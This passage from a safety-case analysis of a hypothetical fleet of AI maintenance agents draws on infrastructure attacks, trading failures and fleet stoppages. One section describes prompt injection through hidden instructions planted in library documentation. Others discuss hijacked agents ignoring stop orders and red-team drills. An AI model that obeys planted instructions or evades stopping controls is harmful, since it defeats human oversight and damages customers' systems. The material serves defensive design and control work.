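On December 29, 2025, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. The farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating electricity. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, by the country's cyber emergency team, notes that the industry commonly reuses accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen login could have given the attackers access to many farms. The attackers had erased too many logs for investigators to confirm this.

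The report contains direct evidence that separate credentials can limit an intrusion. At some farms, the administrator password on the operators' computers was not the default one the attackers knew. The attackers tried to break into those computers, failed, and left them undamaged.

The same day, attackers tried to destroy data at a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. They had captured the system that distributes settings to the plant's computers and used it to send out destructive software, but separate security software on the computers blocked the attack. An AI fleet needs a comparable safeguard that attackers can't control through a captured control plane.

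Attackers took control of machines at a plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces their route from a wind farm through a private mobile network that a grid operator managed. The network let any connected device contact any other. The attackers stopped several controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Staff reset the controllers and loaded backups, and customers kept their heat and electricity.

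### Losing sight and losing command

| Equipment | What staff lost | What the attackers could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enercon turbines | The service link | Disable the modems | Turbines kept running |
| Polish wind and solar farms | Remote view and control | Cut contact, and perhaps stop generation | Farms kept generating |
| Smaller Polish heat plant | Control of some machines | Stop machines and lock staff out | Short outage, no loss of heat |
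| Ukrainian distributors | Control, then view | Open circuit breakers | Blackout for several hours |

The turbines and the Polish farms both kept running, but the farms were at much greater risk of stopping. CERT Polska believes the attackers had enough access to threaten generation there. The farms' steady output may reflect the attackers' choice not to stop them, so a safety case can't cite it as proof of good design. A stronger argument is CERT Polska's finding that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped.

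The example fleet's agents pause within ten minutes of losing their monitoring. Unlike a turbine, which regulates itself and can safely run unwatched for weeks, an AI agent that staff can't see may be following an attacker's instructions, and staff may be unable to tell at first whether they have also lost command of it. Something outside the agents has to enforce the pause, since an agent under an attacker's control may ignore an instruction to stop. This rule also lets an attacker stop the fleet by jamming the monitoring, but the company accepts a higher chance of a mass stoppage than of hostile command.

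### Break-ins at shared AI platforms

Companies that sell AI tools often hold keys to many customers' systems. In April 2026, the cloud platform Vercel disclosed that an attacker had read the settings of a limited group of its customers, some of which could contain passwords and keys. *Vercel Context.ai OAuth Breach 2026* (Choda, 2026) traces the break-in to Context.ai, a start-up whose product connected AI agents to other software. At least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted the product full access. Attackers stole Context.ai's access tokens, which grant access without a password, and used one to take over the employee's account.

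Trend Micro points out that the affected Vercel customers had no direct relationship with Context.ai. An inventory of their own suppliers would have listed Vercel but not Context.ai, where the attack began. According to the software company Arcade (2026), Context.ai had told one customer about a breach in March and learned only through Vercel's investigation that the breach was larger.

Vercel (2026) told customers to replace exposed keys and warned that deleting a project wouldn't make its stolen keys harmless. Vercel closed the incident on October 16, almost six months after disclosing it.

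Other AI platforms have exposed more customers at once. In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat platform, to take data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts, according to Admin By Request's *Salesloft Drift AI Agent Vulnerability Leads to Widespread Data Theft*. In May 2026, Braintrust, which helps companies monitor their AI models, asked every customer to replace the keys it stored for them. It had identified only one affected customer by then, according to TechCrunch's *AI evaluation startup Braintrust confirms breach*. A supplier that only monitors a fleet can therefore still give attackers a way into it.

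None of these accounts describes an attacker steering customers' agents. They are good evidence that one platform can expose many organisations, but we can't use them to estimate the yearly probability that an attacker will take command of a fleet.

### Twenty credentials from one gateway

The example company could give each of its 20 cells a separate credential for customers' systems. To see what this gains, suppose each cell's stored credential has a 1% chance of theft in a year. If all the cells use the same credential, the chance that an attacker obtains it is:

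1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

If the cells share one credential, a single theft gives an attacker command of 10,000 agents. If each cell has its own, a single theft gives command of 500, which is within the company's limit. To exceed that limit, the attacker needs credentials from two cells. If credentials expire every midnight and thefts are independent, the chance that credentials from two cells will be stolen on the same day is about 1 in 20,000 per year.

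But the permission gateway issues all 20 credentials. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance of capturing it in a year.

| Arrangement | Agents reached with one stolen credential | Agents reached through a captured gateway | Yearly chance of hostile command |
|---|---|---|---|
| One credential for all cells | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20% |
| One credential per cell, all from the same gateway | 500 | 10,000 | 2% |

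Separate credentials cut the risk to a tenth, but it is still twice the limit. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the gateway. Dividing the fleet into 100 cells would make almost no difference.

The company could instead have each cell issue its own credentials, under different administrators. If half of the gateway's 2% risk came from stolen administrator accounts, this would confine each of those break-ins to one cell. The other half might come from flaws in the gateway software, and if all 20 issuers ran that software, one flaw would let an intruder into all of them. The yearly risk would be a little over 1%, provided staff discovered a captured issuer within a week. To get clearly below the limit, the company needs a second check that doesn't share the gateway's software or administrators. For example, each cell could require approval from a small, separate program with a fixed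 list of permitted actions.

Separate credentials also make it easier to respond to a suspected theft. Staff can cancel one cell's credential, which stops only that cell's 500 agents. If the whole fleet shared a credential, cancelling it would stop all 10,000 agents, so staff might wait until they were certain of the theft.

### Signed updates

A digital signature lets a machine check that a release came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. In Poland, attackers loaded corrupted software onto controllers at many of the farms. Some of the controllers could check signatures, but CERT Polska found that none of those had the check turned on, and a known flaw would have let attackers bypass it anyway. The company should therefore test whether every cell rejects a badly signed release, rather than rely on a supplier's list of features.

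Signing only the software would not protect against an attack like the one on Viasat, in which legitimate management commands disabled the modems. Gateway rules, prompts and orders to the agents need signatures too.

An attacker who captures the signing system can make a harmful release look genuine. The company can make this harder by requiring signatures from two people whose keys are on separate machines. Each cell can also enforce the rollout delay itself, so that no central command can shorten it. A malicious release with valid signatures would then reach the first 500 agents before any others. The shortest stage the company allows is 20 minutes, so staff would have at least that long to notice the release before the other cells accepted it.

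### One input that misleads every copy

An attacker may not need a credential. Suppose someone plants a hidden instruction in the public documentation of a software library. The agents read that page in 10% of their tasks, and the instruction works one time in five. Agents then follow it in about seven tasks a minute, and after about 75 minutes the harm involves more than 500 agents. Separate credentials don't slow this down, because each misled agent uses its own valid one.

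All the agents run the same model, so text that misleads one will probably mislead many others. Anyone who can buy access to that model can also refine the text without the company seeing the failed attempts. A low attack success rate in the company's own tests is therefore weak evidence that the fleet will resist a real attack.

The company can keep its own copy of outside documentation and release changes to one cell first, as it does with other updates. If 2% of that cell's tasks went visibly wrong, staff would have a 95% chance of seeing a failure within about nine minutes. Customers' code and messages change too often to be released in stages. For these, the gateway can limit each agent to the changes its current task requires, and raise an alarm when agents in several cells attempt the same rare command within a few minutes. These limits reduce the damage a misled agent can do, but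 they don't make the model harder to mislead, and the agent could still do harm within its task.

### Regaining control

CISA advises operators to plan for a control system that is actively working against safe operation. For the example fleet, this means a drill in which testers control the gateway, approve whatever they like and hide the alarms. Staff have to regain control of the fleet without using the gateway. They can cut the cells' network connections, ask customers to cancel the agents' access, and rebuild the gateway from offline copies with new keys. Ukrainian staff could operate substations manually, but nobody can do 500,000 maintenance tasks a day by hand, so most of the work has to wait. If rebuilding takes more than four hours, the company has suffered a mass stoppage even though it has regained command.

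The example company's staff should shut the attacker out before they restore anything, and keep a copy of the logs where the gateway can't delete them. At the smaller Polish plant, staff began recovery at about 7:30 a.m., but the attackers stayed active in the network until about 10:10. The plant had at first assumed that a contractor working on site had made a mistake. Resetting the controllers also erased their logs.

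Ten failed break-ins by testers are weaker evidence than ten faulty releases stopped in trials, because a real attacker will look for a route the testers didn't try. The company can partly address this by giving the testers full control of each component in the dependency inventory, one at a time, instead of making them break in. The testers then count how many agents follow their commands. If the count exceeds 500 for any component, the intrusion claim is false, however well the company guards that component.

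## Showing that the fleet can be stopped in time, and that stopping is safe

The stopping claim covers harm that gets past the other four, such as damage from a latent defect. It has two halves:

- Before the stop, harmful changes involve no more than 500 agents.
- After the stop, the agents are in a safe state, a condition they can enter and stay in without causing harm.

Stopping the fleet quickly can conflict with stopping it safely, because the quickest way to stop an agent is to cut it off in the middle of a task.

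### The stopping formula

The harm done before a stop depends on how fast the harm accumulates and how long the stop takes:

harm before the stop = harm per minute × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)

Detection ends when a person or a program identifies the harm, decision ends with the order to halt, and action ends when the last agent has stopped.

Suppose the example company has an automatic stop that takes two minutes, one to detect the harm and one to reach every cell. A manual stop takes 45 minutes: ten for people to notice the problem, 30 to decide and five to act. The fleet completes about 350 tasks a minute. If a fault makes 1% of tasks fail, the automatic stop allows about seven harmful changes and the manual stop about 156, so either is fast enough. If 10% fail, the figures are about 70 and 1,560, and the manual stop comes half an hour too late. If every task fails,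 even the automatic stop is too slow, because it allows about 690 harmful changes.

The next table turns the formula around and shows how severe a fault can be before a stop of a given speed fails.

| Time from first harm to stop | Tasks completed | Largest share that can fail without involving more than 500 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 690 | 72% |
| 45 minutes | 15,600 | 3% |
| 1 day | 500,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
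| 10 days | 5 million | 1 in 10,000 |

The update claim does not cover harm that takes more than six days to appear, so the safety case relies on the stopping claim for it. But the last row shows that stopping gives little protection against such harm, because nobody will stop the fleet over damage they haven't noticed. The company therefore needs backups that go back further than the longest time it thinks harm could plausibly take to appear.

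For fast harm, the operator can reduce the rate of damage as well as the time it takes to stop the fleet. If every database change waits five minutes as a draft, a stop that takes two minutes can cancel the drafts before they take effect, so even the worst fault does no damage. This works only if the monitoring service can recognise a harmful change from the draft. A 45-minute wait would give people the same chance to catch harmful changes, but an agent's average task takes only about 29 minutes, so customers would wait much longer for their work.

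### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of the country's share trading. On August 1, 2012, it lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of unwanted trades. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, explained the cause in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, which split large orders into small ones, but left it on its servers. Power Peg used a counter to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop at the right point if it ran.

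In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the eight servers of its order router, a few at a time. The new code reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the new type of order correctly, but on the eighth the same orders activated Power Peg. Knight's router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders.

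Knight had almost an hour and a half of warning before the market opened. Starting at 8:01 a.m., its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Senior employees did notice the positions building up at the opening, so Knight spent most of the 45 minutes deciding how to respond and acting.

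Technicians looked for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so orders sent to those servers also activated Power Peg. If orders were spread evenly across the servers, the attempted repair could have made the harm grow up to eight times as fast.

The average loss was about $10 million a minute, so a stop after two minutes would have cost roughly $20 million. Knight already had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but nothing connected that limit to the router. Knight's positions grew by roughly $2.5 million a second, to about $6.65 billion, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have taken effect in about a second.

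The example company can draw two rules from this. Staff on duty may halt a cell or the whole fleet without knowing what is wrong. Staff wait until the agents have stopped before attempting a repair, and then try it in one cell.

### The Flash Crash, May 2010

Knight had to stop its own machines, but on May 6, 2010, an exchange briefly halted trading for everyone on it. US share prices plunged that afternoon and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. The SEC and the CFTC, the US futures regulator, investigated together and traced the crash to one large sale when traders were already nervous.

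The stopping formula assumes a steady rate of harm, but the rate can rise as harm accumulates. This happened in the May 6 flash crash, when a trader wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader's program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other automated traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Agents that copy one another's mistakes could produce the same pattern.

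At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the CME exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange didn't execute any (IFM, 2011). Prices then steadied and began to rise. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* adds that the selling program kept running until 2:51, while prices were rising. Since the program was still selling, the pause seems to have worked by giving buyers time to return.

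The pause didn't fully restore the market. The futures industry body FIA reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of waiting orders stayed much lower than before. Prices of individual shares also kept collapsing after the pause. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to withdraw when prices moved sharply, which is prudent for one firm. But when many withdrew together, some shares had almost no buyers left and briefly traded for a penny.

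The causes remain in dispute. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* quotes one market participant who denied that its trades had been disruptive, arguing that the price of the E-mini rose while it was trading. Five years later, US prosecutors also blamed a trader in London who had placed large orders that he meant to cancel. The value of the pause doesn't depend on who was right, because the safeguard reacted to the price, whatever the cause.

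### Limits, kill functions and halts

Financial markets now have several layers of stopping controls, and each has a counterpart for an AI fleet.

| Control | In financial markets | In the example fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | The broker's system refuses orders that are too large, too many or duplicated | Each cell refuses changes above a set number per minute |
| Kill function | A firm cancels all its waiting orders at once | Staff cancel all drafts and block new commands |
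| Pause in one product | The exchange briefly stops trading in one share or contract | A program pauses one cell |
| Market-wide halt | All share trading stops | A program or a person stops all 20 cells |

In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to have pre-trade limits, including a limit on the firm's total exposure. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. EU standards for automated trading, which took effect in 2018, require firms to have a kill function and monitoring that raises an alert within five seconds.

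The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded before the failure that the firm met it. They had listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one functioned, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). A safety case that lists a fleet's stop buttons can likewise fail to consider what would happen in a malfunction.

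The Flash Crash led to halts for single shares. From June 2010, exchanges had to stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). US regulators later replaced this rule with price bands. They also halt the whole market for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% and again at 13%, and close it for the day at 20%.

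A halt can also speed up selling, because traders who expect it may rush to sell first. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016, with a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and closure for the day after 7%. Prices twice hit the first limit and then reached the second within minutes of reopening, and China suspended the rule after four days of trading. In March 2020, US markets hit their first limit, 7%, on four days but never reached the second, 13%. The wider gap between the US limits may explain some of the difference, but nobody knows what prices would have done without the halts.

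AI traders could make this harder to manage, since agents that share a model or copy one another may all sell at once. Maintenance agents aren't trying to sell before a price falls further, so the prospect of a halt shouldn't make them rush. Their customers might still send urgent work as soon as they hear that the fleet may stop.

### Automatic stops and human restarts

A program that halts agents within two minutes has to act on weak evidence and will sometimes halt them unnecessarily. These false alarms are acceptable if the company restarts the agents quickly, because a 20-minute interruption is far below the four-hour limit for a mass stoppage.

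Restarts can go wrong, however. If false alarms stop the fleet ten times a year, and each stop has a 1% chance of lasting more than four hours, the yearly chance of a mass stoppage is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

That alone uses nearly all of the company's 10% limit and leaves no room for outages. The company can therefore let a program pause one cell on weak evidence, since that stops only 500 agents. The program would stop the whole fleet only when two cells show the same sign of harm within a minute. A fault that makes every task fail would show up in all 20 cells almost at once, so waiting for a second cell should add little delay.

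People decide when to restart. They aren't under the same pressure as the staff at Knight, because the harm has already stopped.

### The Wuhan robotaxi failure, March 2026

All of this assumes that a stopped agent is harmless. On the evening of March 31, 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go driverless taxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China, some on elevated roads, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu. Police reported no injuries.

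凤凰网's column *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) describes severe congestion on the city's ring roads and several collisions in which other drivers rear-ended stopped cars. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours, and neither the emergency button nor the phone in the car brought help. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) repeats another passenger's account of reaching an operator within seconds, opening the door and walking away.

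According to the column, a lost connection to Baidu's cloud made the cars carry out their "minimal risk" strategy and stop where they were. The police mentioned only a system failure, and by early September Baidu still hadn't published the cause. By then China had lifted a suspension of robotaxi permits that followed the incident (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*), and Baidu had quietly restarted part of its Wuhan service in the suburbs.

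If the column is right, each car did what its designers intended. Stopping in place is a reasonable last resort for one car on a quiet street, but it is much worse on a ring road, and worse still when dozens of cars do it and block the people coming to help. Waymo's cars had caused similar trouble in San Francisco three months earlier by waiting in the road for answers. A safety case should therefore test whether the safe state is still safe when the whole fleet is in it.

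Wuhan is also relevant to how a stop command reaches the instances. An operator can send an order to stop, but it may not arrive if the network has failed. The operator can instead require each instance to stop whenever it loses contact. This works without a network, but an outage then stops every instance it disconnects. The example fleet uses the second method when it pauses agents that have lost their monitoring, which is acceptable only because the agents first have up to ten minutes to complete or undo a change.

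China has drafted a mandatory safety standard that would require cars to carry out a reasonable manoeuvre by themselves when communication is unstable or remote help fails. On a ring road, that would probably mean leaving at the next exit before parking.

### The US ground stop, November 2026

Aircraft can't stop in place, so air traffic control has had to find another way to halt a fleet. At about 3:30 p.m. on November 13, 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, had a technical problem and ordered a nationwide ground stop as a precaution (FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*). The fault affected communications at all the centres that control aircraft between airports, according to ABC News' *Nationwide ground stop lifted after more than 4 hours* (2026).

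A ground stop prevents aircraft on the ground from taking off, while those already in the air continue and land. ABC News' *FAA ground stop live updates* (2026) quotes Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy as saying that "everyone landed". The order thus treated aircraft differently depending on whether they were already in a safe state.

The FAA had settled the main rules long before. Its *Section 13. Ground Stop(s)* makes a ground stop override every other traffic measure, and no aircraft covered by it may leave without the approval of whoever ordered the stop. Knight's technicians lacked this kind of clear authority. Because a ground stop is so restrictive, FAA staff must also consider milder measures.

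The example company can copy the release rule and combine it with the supervision rule. Both the person who ordered the stop and someone who took no part in the first diagnosis must then approve the restart. If a program ordered the stop, the shift leader gives the first approval instead.

Airlines and other operators cancelled 12,462 flights on the day of the stop, according to Kerravala's *Six days, six outages* (2026), and the order lasted more than four hours, long enough to count as a mass stoppage under the example company's definition. But PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026) notes that it was only the second nationwide stop since the attacks of September 11, 2001.

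The cause is less clear than the procedure. Duffy blamed old, overloaded routers at a news conference where he asked Congress for $50 billion to replace such equipment. CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) cites sources who said a network update had caused a reboot and a crash, and the two explanations may both be true. The safe landings are good evidence that the FAA chose the right kind of stop, though they don't show how close the airborne flights came to danger.

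### Choosing a safe state for each task

Stopping a software agent is sometimes safe and sometimes dangerous. The company therefore has to check what would happen if each of the agents' tasks were stopped halfway.

| Task | If the agent stops halfway | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Update a library in a separate copy of the code | No harm | Stop at once |
| Move records to a new database format | Some records are in each format, and the customer's programs fail | All records in one format |
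| Replace a password | The old one no longer works, and the customer's services don't have the new one | A password that every service has |
| Turn off a firewall rule to install a repair | The system stays open to attack | Rule switched on again |
| Install a new version on a group of servers | Old and new servers handle the same data differently | One version on all servers |

Many agents can be at a dangerous point at once. Suppose one task in ten contains a dangerous step that lasts three minutes. About 35 of these tasks pass through the fleet each minute, so about 104 agents are in the middle of a dangerous step at any moment. An instant halt, perhaps triggered by a false alarm, would leave about 104 customers with damaged systems.

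Letting the agents finish their tasks is like letting aircraft land. It is the right choice when the control plane has failed but the agents are healthy. If the agents may be at fault or under an attacker's control, letting them finish may complete the harm.

To avoid having to trust the agents, the company can extend the conventional program that completes or undoes database changes when the model fails, so that it covers every dangerous step. Before a dangerous step begins, the agent has to record what it is about to change and how to reverse it, and the program checks that record. Staff then need only two kinds of stop:

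- Landing: agents finish their current step and start nothing else. Staff use this for outages and overloads.
- Cut-off: the cell blocks every command from its agents, and the program restores the customers' systems. Staff use this when they suspect harmful changes or an attack.

If the program works, a cut-off is the better default when staff can't tell which situation they are in. If the program failed on one change in 50, cutting off the whole fleet would leave about two damaged systems instead of 104.

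A safe state also has to stay safe for as long as the stop lasts. A paused agent may have locked part of a customer's code so that nobody else can edit it. A ten-minute lock does little harm, but a four-hour lock may prevent the customer's engineers from repairing an urgent fault. The program should release such locks soon after the stop begins and tell customers which tasks remain unfinished.

### Timing and testing the stop

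The company should time detection, decision and action separately in its drills, because a single total may not show which step is slow. A faster warning system would have gained Knight almost nothing. The drill should run without the usual login or update channel, starting with a harmless imitation of a harmful change and ending when the last agent has stopped. The safety case should use the slowest result, since an average of two minutes could include a stop that took ten.

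To test the cut-off, engineers can halt one cell at random moments while it works on copies of customers' databases. Each halt interrupts about five agents during a dangerous step, so about 60 halts give 300 interrupted changes. If the program restores all 300, the company can be roughly 95% confident that the program fails on fewer than 1% of such changes.

That figure assumes the changes fail independently, and in a real stop they may not. After a fleet-wide cut-off, the program would have to repair about 104 systems at once, possibly through a network that is already failing. At least one drill should therefore stop all 20 cells together.

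## Judging how much the evidence proves

Most of the figures behind the five claims assume that test results are independent. The fleet's operating record fits this assumption badly because all 10,000 agents run the same version on the same dates and encounter the same changes in the outside world. A day of 500,000 tasks without harm is therefore much weaker evidence than 500,000 independent tasks would be.

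### How many independent tasks a day is worth

Statisticians correct for such overlap with the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise average:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of observations, *m* is the number in each cluster and *r* is the correlation within a cluster. At *r* = 0 the observations are independent. At *r* = 1 each cluster counts as a single observation (*Adding Error Bars to Evals*, 2024).

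If one day's tasks form one cluster and *r* is 0.01, the day is worth about 100 independent tasks:

500,000 / (1 + 499,999 × 0.01) ≈ 100

The variance formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) implies that a single cluster is never worth more than 1/*r* independent observations, where *r* is the correlation between observations in the cluster. Doubling the fleet would therefore add almost nothing to the evidence from one day. A hundred days would be worth about 10,000 independent tasks, but only if the days were independent, and they aren't if the same release ran on all of them.

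Nobody has measured *r* for a fleet like this, but 0.01 isn't extreme. A fleet would have that correlation if a shared fault occurred one day in 1,000 and made 1% of that day's tasks fail. For a fault that is either present all day or absent, *r* is roughly the share of tasks that fail on a bad day. If the fault made every task fail, *r* would be 1 and the whole day would count as one observation.

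Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns that the formula only approximates the variance, so analysts shouldn't treat its result as a real number of tests. Kaur recommends also reporting a second bound from a model of the dependence, such as the beta-binomial, in which the failure rate varies between clusters. The choice of bound matters a great deal for a day with no harmful changes.

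| How the company treats the day | 95% upper bound on harmful changes |
|---|---|
| 500,000 independent tasks | 1 task in 167,000 |
| Beta-binomial model with *r* = 0.01 | 1 task in 280 |
| 100 independent tasks | 1 task in 33 |

The same correction applies to drills. In the supervision drill, reviewers had to refuse 59 harmful requests during one night shift. If answers from the same night have a correlation of 0.1, the 59 requests provide only as much evidence as about nine independent ones. Ten requests on each of six nights would provide as much evidence as about 32 independent ones.

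Kaur argues that an attack campaign counts as one trial if the tester adapts each attempt to the last, even if the campaign includes a hundred attempts. How much a failed campaign proves depends on how often the same testers would succeed against a vulnerable system and against an acceptable one. If those rates are 90% and 10%, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the system is vulnerable by a factor of nine. If they are 90% and 85%, five failed campaigns cut the odds by a factor of less than eight. The company can estimate the success rate against a vulnerable system by having the testers attack a copy of the fleet with a known weakness.

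### The limits of a clean record

Independent days still add up slowly. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how anyone could show that an aircraft's software will cause a catastrophe less than once in a billion hours. Suppose a program has a constant failure rate, has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, and the assessor has no other reason to trust or distrust it. The chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is then:

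*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A program that has run without failure has even odds of running without failure for the same length of time again. To get even odds for a billion hours, engineers would have to test it for a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years.

For a shared fault in the example fleet, one clean year gives a 50% chance of a clean second year. The company would need 99 clean years to bring the chance of a mass wrong action in the next year down to its 1% limit. Running 10,000 agents doesn't shorten the wait, because the fault would strike them all on the same day.

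Finding and fixing faults during testing helps less as time goes on, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. They also considered other evidence, including the developer's past successes, redundant programs and mathematical proof. Combining these supported somewhat stronger claims, but the claims were still far weaker than the most critical systems needed.

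Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stood by this argument but rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, so the doubt was now whether the test equipment judged the results correctly. An AI company could simulate ten million maintenance tasks and learn little if its grading program doesn't detect subtly harmful changes.

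One solution in the 1993 paper is to design the software's surroundings so that it doesn't have to be extremely reliable. Under British nuclear guidance of the time, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. The example company's cells, backups and automatic stops serve the same purpose.

### Starting from a limited belief

An assessor usually has some reason to trust a system before testing it. Bayesian statistics can combine this prior confidence with test results, but the usual methods require a probability for every possible failure rate, which few people could justify. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement of belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the example used in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). The method then finds the most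 pessimistic set of beliefs that fits this statement.

Suppose the assessor has confidence *c* that the failure rate is at most *a*, and wants to show that it is at most a larger value *b*. After *n* independent tests without a failure, the lowest justified confidence is:

*c*(1 − *a*)ⁿ / [*c*(1 − *a*)ⁿ + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

In the pessimistic case, the failure rate is exactly *a* if the assessor is right and just above *b* if the assessor is wrong, which makes these two possibilities hardest to tell apart. The next table applies the formula to two claims about the example fleet. For harmful changes, *a* is 1 task in a million and *b* is 1 in 100,000. For a shared fault, *a* is a 0.1% chance per year and *b* is 1%.

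| Confidence before testing | Clean tasks needed for 95% confidence | Clean years needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 330,000 | 330 |
| 80% | 170,000 | 170 |
| 90% | 83,000 | 83 |

The standard calculation, which assumes no prior belief, required 300,000 clean tasks. An assessor who can justify 90% confidence before testing needs almost three-quarters fewer. But no plausible prior belief makes the shared-fault claim testable within the life of a company. For that claim, the method is mainly useful for showing how much of the final confidence came from the prior belief.

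Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended the method to tests that may depend on one another. Failures can cluster because difficult inputs arrive together, or because one failure corrupts the program's memory and causes the next. They found that assuming independence is sometimes harmless. But if the assessor starts with too little confidence in the program, a long run without failures can eventually reduce that confidence, because it also fits a program that seldom starts to fail but then keeps failing. A few isolated failures can even be more reassuring than none, since they are evidence against clustering.

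The logs also have to record the kind of each failure. A permission gateway fails both when it blocks a safe command, which causes a delay, and when it allows a harmful one, which may destroy a database. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that a log that records failures without their kind can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when an assessor tries to use it cautiously.

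### What still counts after an update

An update changes the system that produced the record. According to McDermid and colleagues, safety engineers have traditionally examined updates less closely than the original deployment. That practice is hard to defend for software, because a bad fix can reduce reliability by any amount, as Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculated how much confidence an old safety record adds after conditions change. In their example, a driverless car moves from winter to summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the assessor could be 84.4% confident that the car fails in at most 1 scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raised this to 89.9%, about the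 same as adding 120 more summer scenarios. Further winter driving would add little, because the remaining doubt is about whether the two seasons are comparable.

The car's software stayed the same in that example, and the researchers left software updates for later work. A new AI model may change behaviour in ways that are harder to predict than the effects of a change of season, so counting 1,000 old tasks as 120 new ones would probably overstate the evidence. For claims about what the model does, the example company should restart its count at zero.

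Much of the other evidence still applies after a model update. If a cell can block every command from its agents within a minute, it can probably do so whichever model they run. The reviewers' drill results are less likely to still apply, since the new model's harmful requests may look different from the old one's.

The release process's track record is also evidence, though limited. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a development method that has succeeded *n* times out of *n*. If the assessor starts with no opinion, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 52 safe weekly releases, the next one has a 98% chance of being safe, but by the same reasoning, the chance that all of the next 52 are safe is only about 50%. Both figures assume that the releases are similar, so a year of small prompt changes is little evidence that the first change of model will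 be safe.

### Evidence from other industries

None of the outages, blackouts and trading losses behind the five claims happened in a fleet of AI agents, but they can still refute a general claim. For example, Microsoft's dormant July bug shows that a slow, careful rollout won't always reveal every defect. But it doesn't show how often such defects occur at Microsoft, let alone in an AI fleet.

An assessor who estimates a rate from other systems needs a representative sample of them and a reason to think the new system belongs to the same population. Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted measure of similarity between software products, even for two products that both controlled aircraft, which are more alike than a maintenance agent and an electricity grid.

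Published incidents are also far from representative, since companies seldom report the bad releases they stop early. If staged rollouts stopped 990 of 1,000 bad releases, the public reports might cover only the other ten. Published studies have the same problem. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) advises treating published effects as upper bounds, because journals favour significant results and small studies reach significance mainly when they overestimate the effect.

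Selection can also hide danger. Companies often don't publish near misses, and an operator's account may be incomplete, as Viasat's first one was.

Incidents are most useful as a source of tests, like the trial releases for the update claim. Once engineers have sent an oversized file like Cloudflare's to a test cell, the safety case can cite the result instead of relying on how similar the two companies are.

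### The Nimrod aircraft and confirmation bias

On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, had missed this danger.

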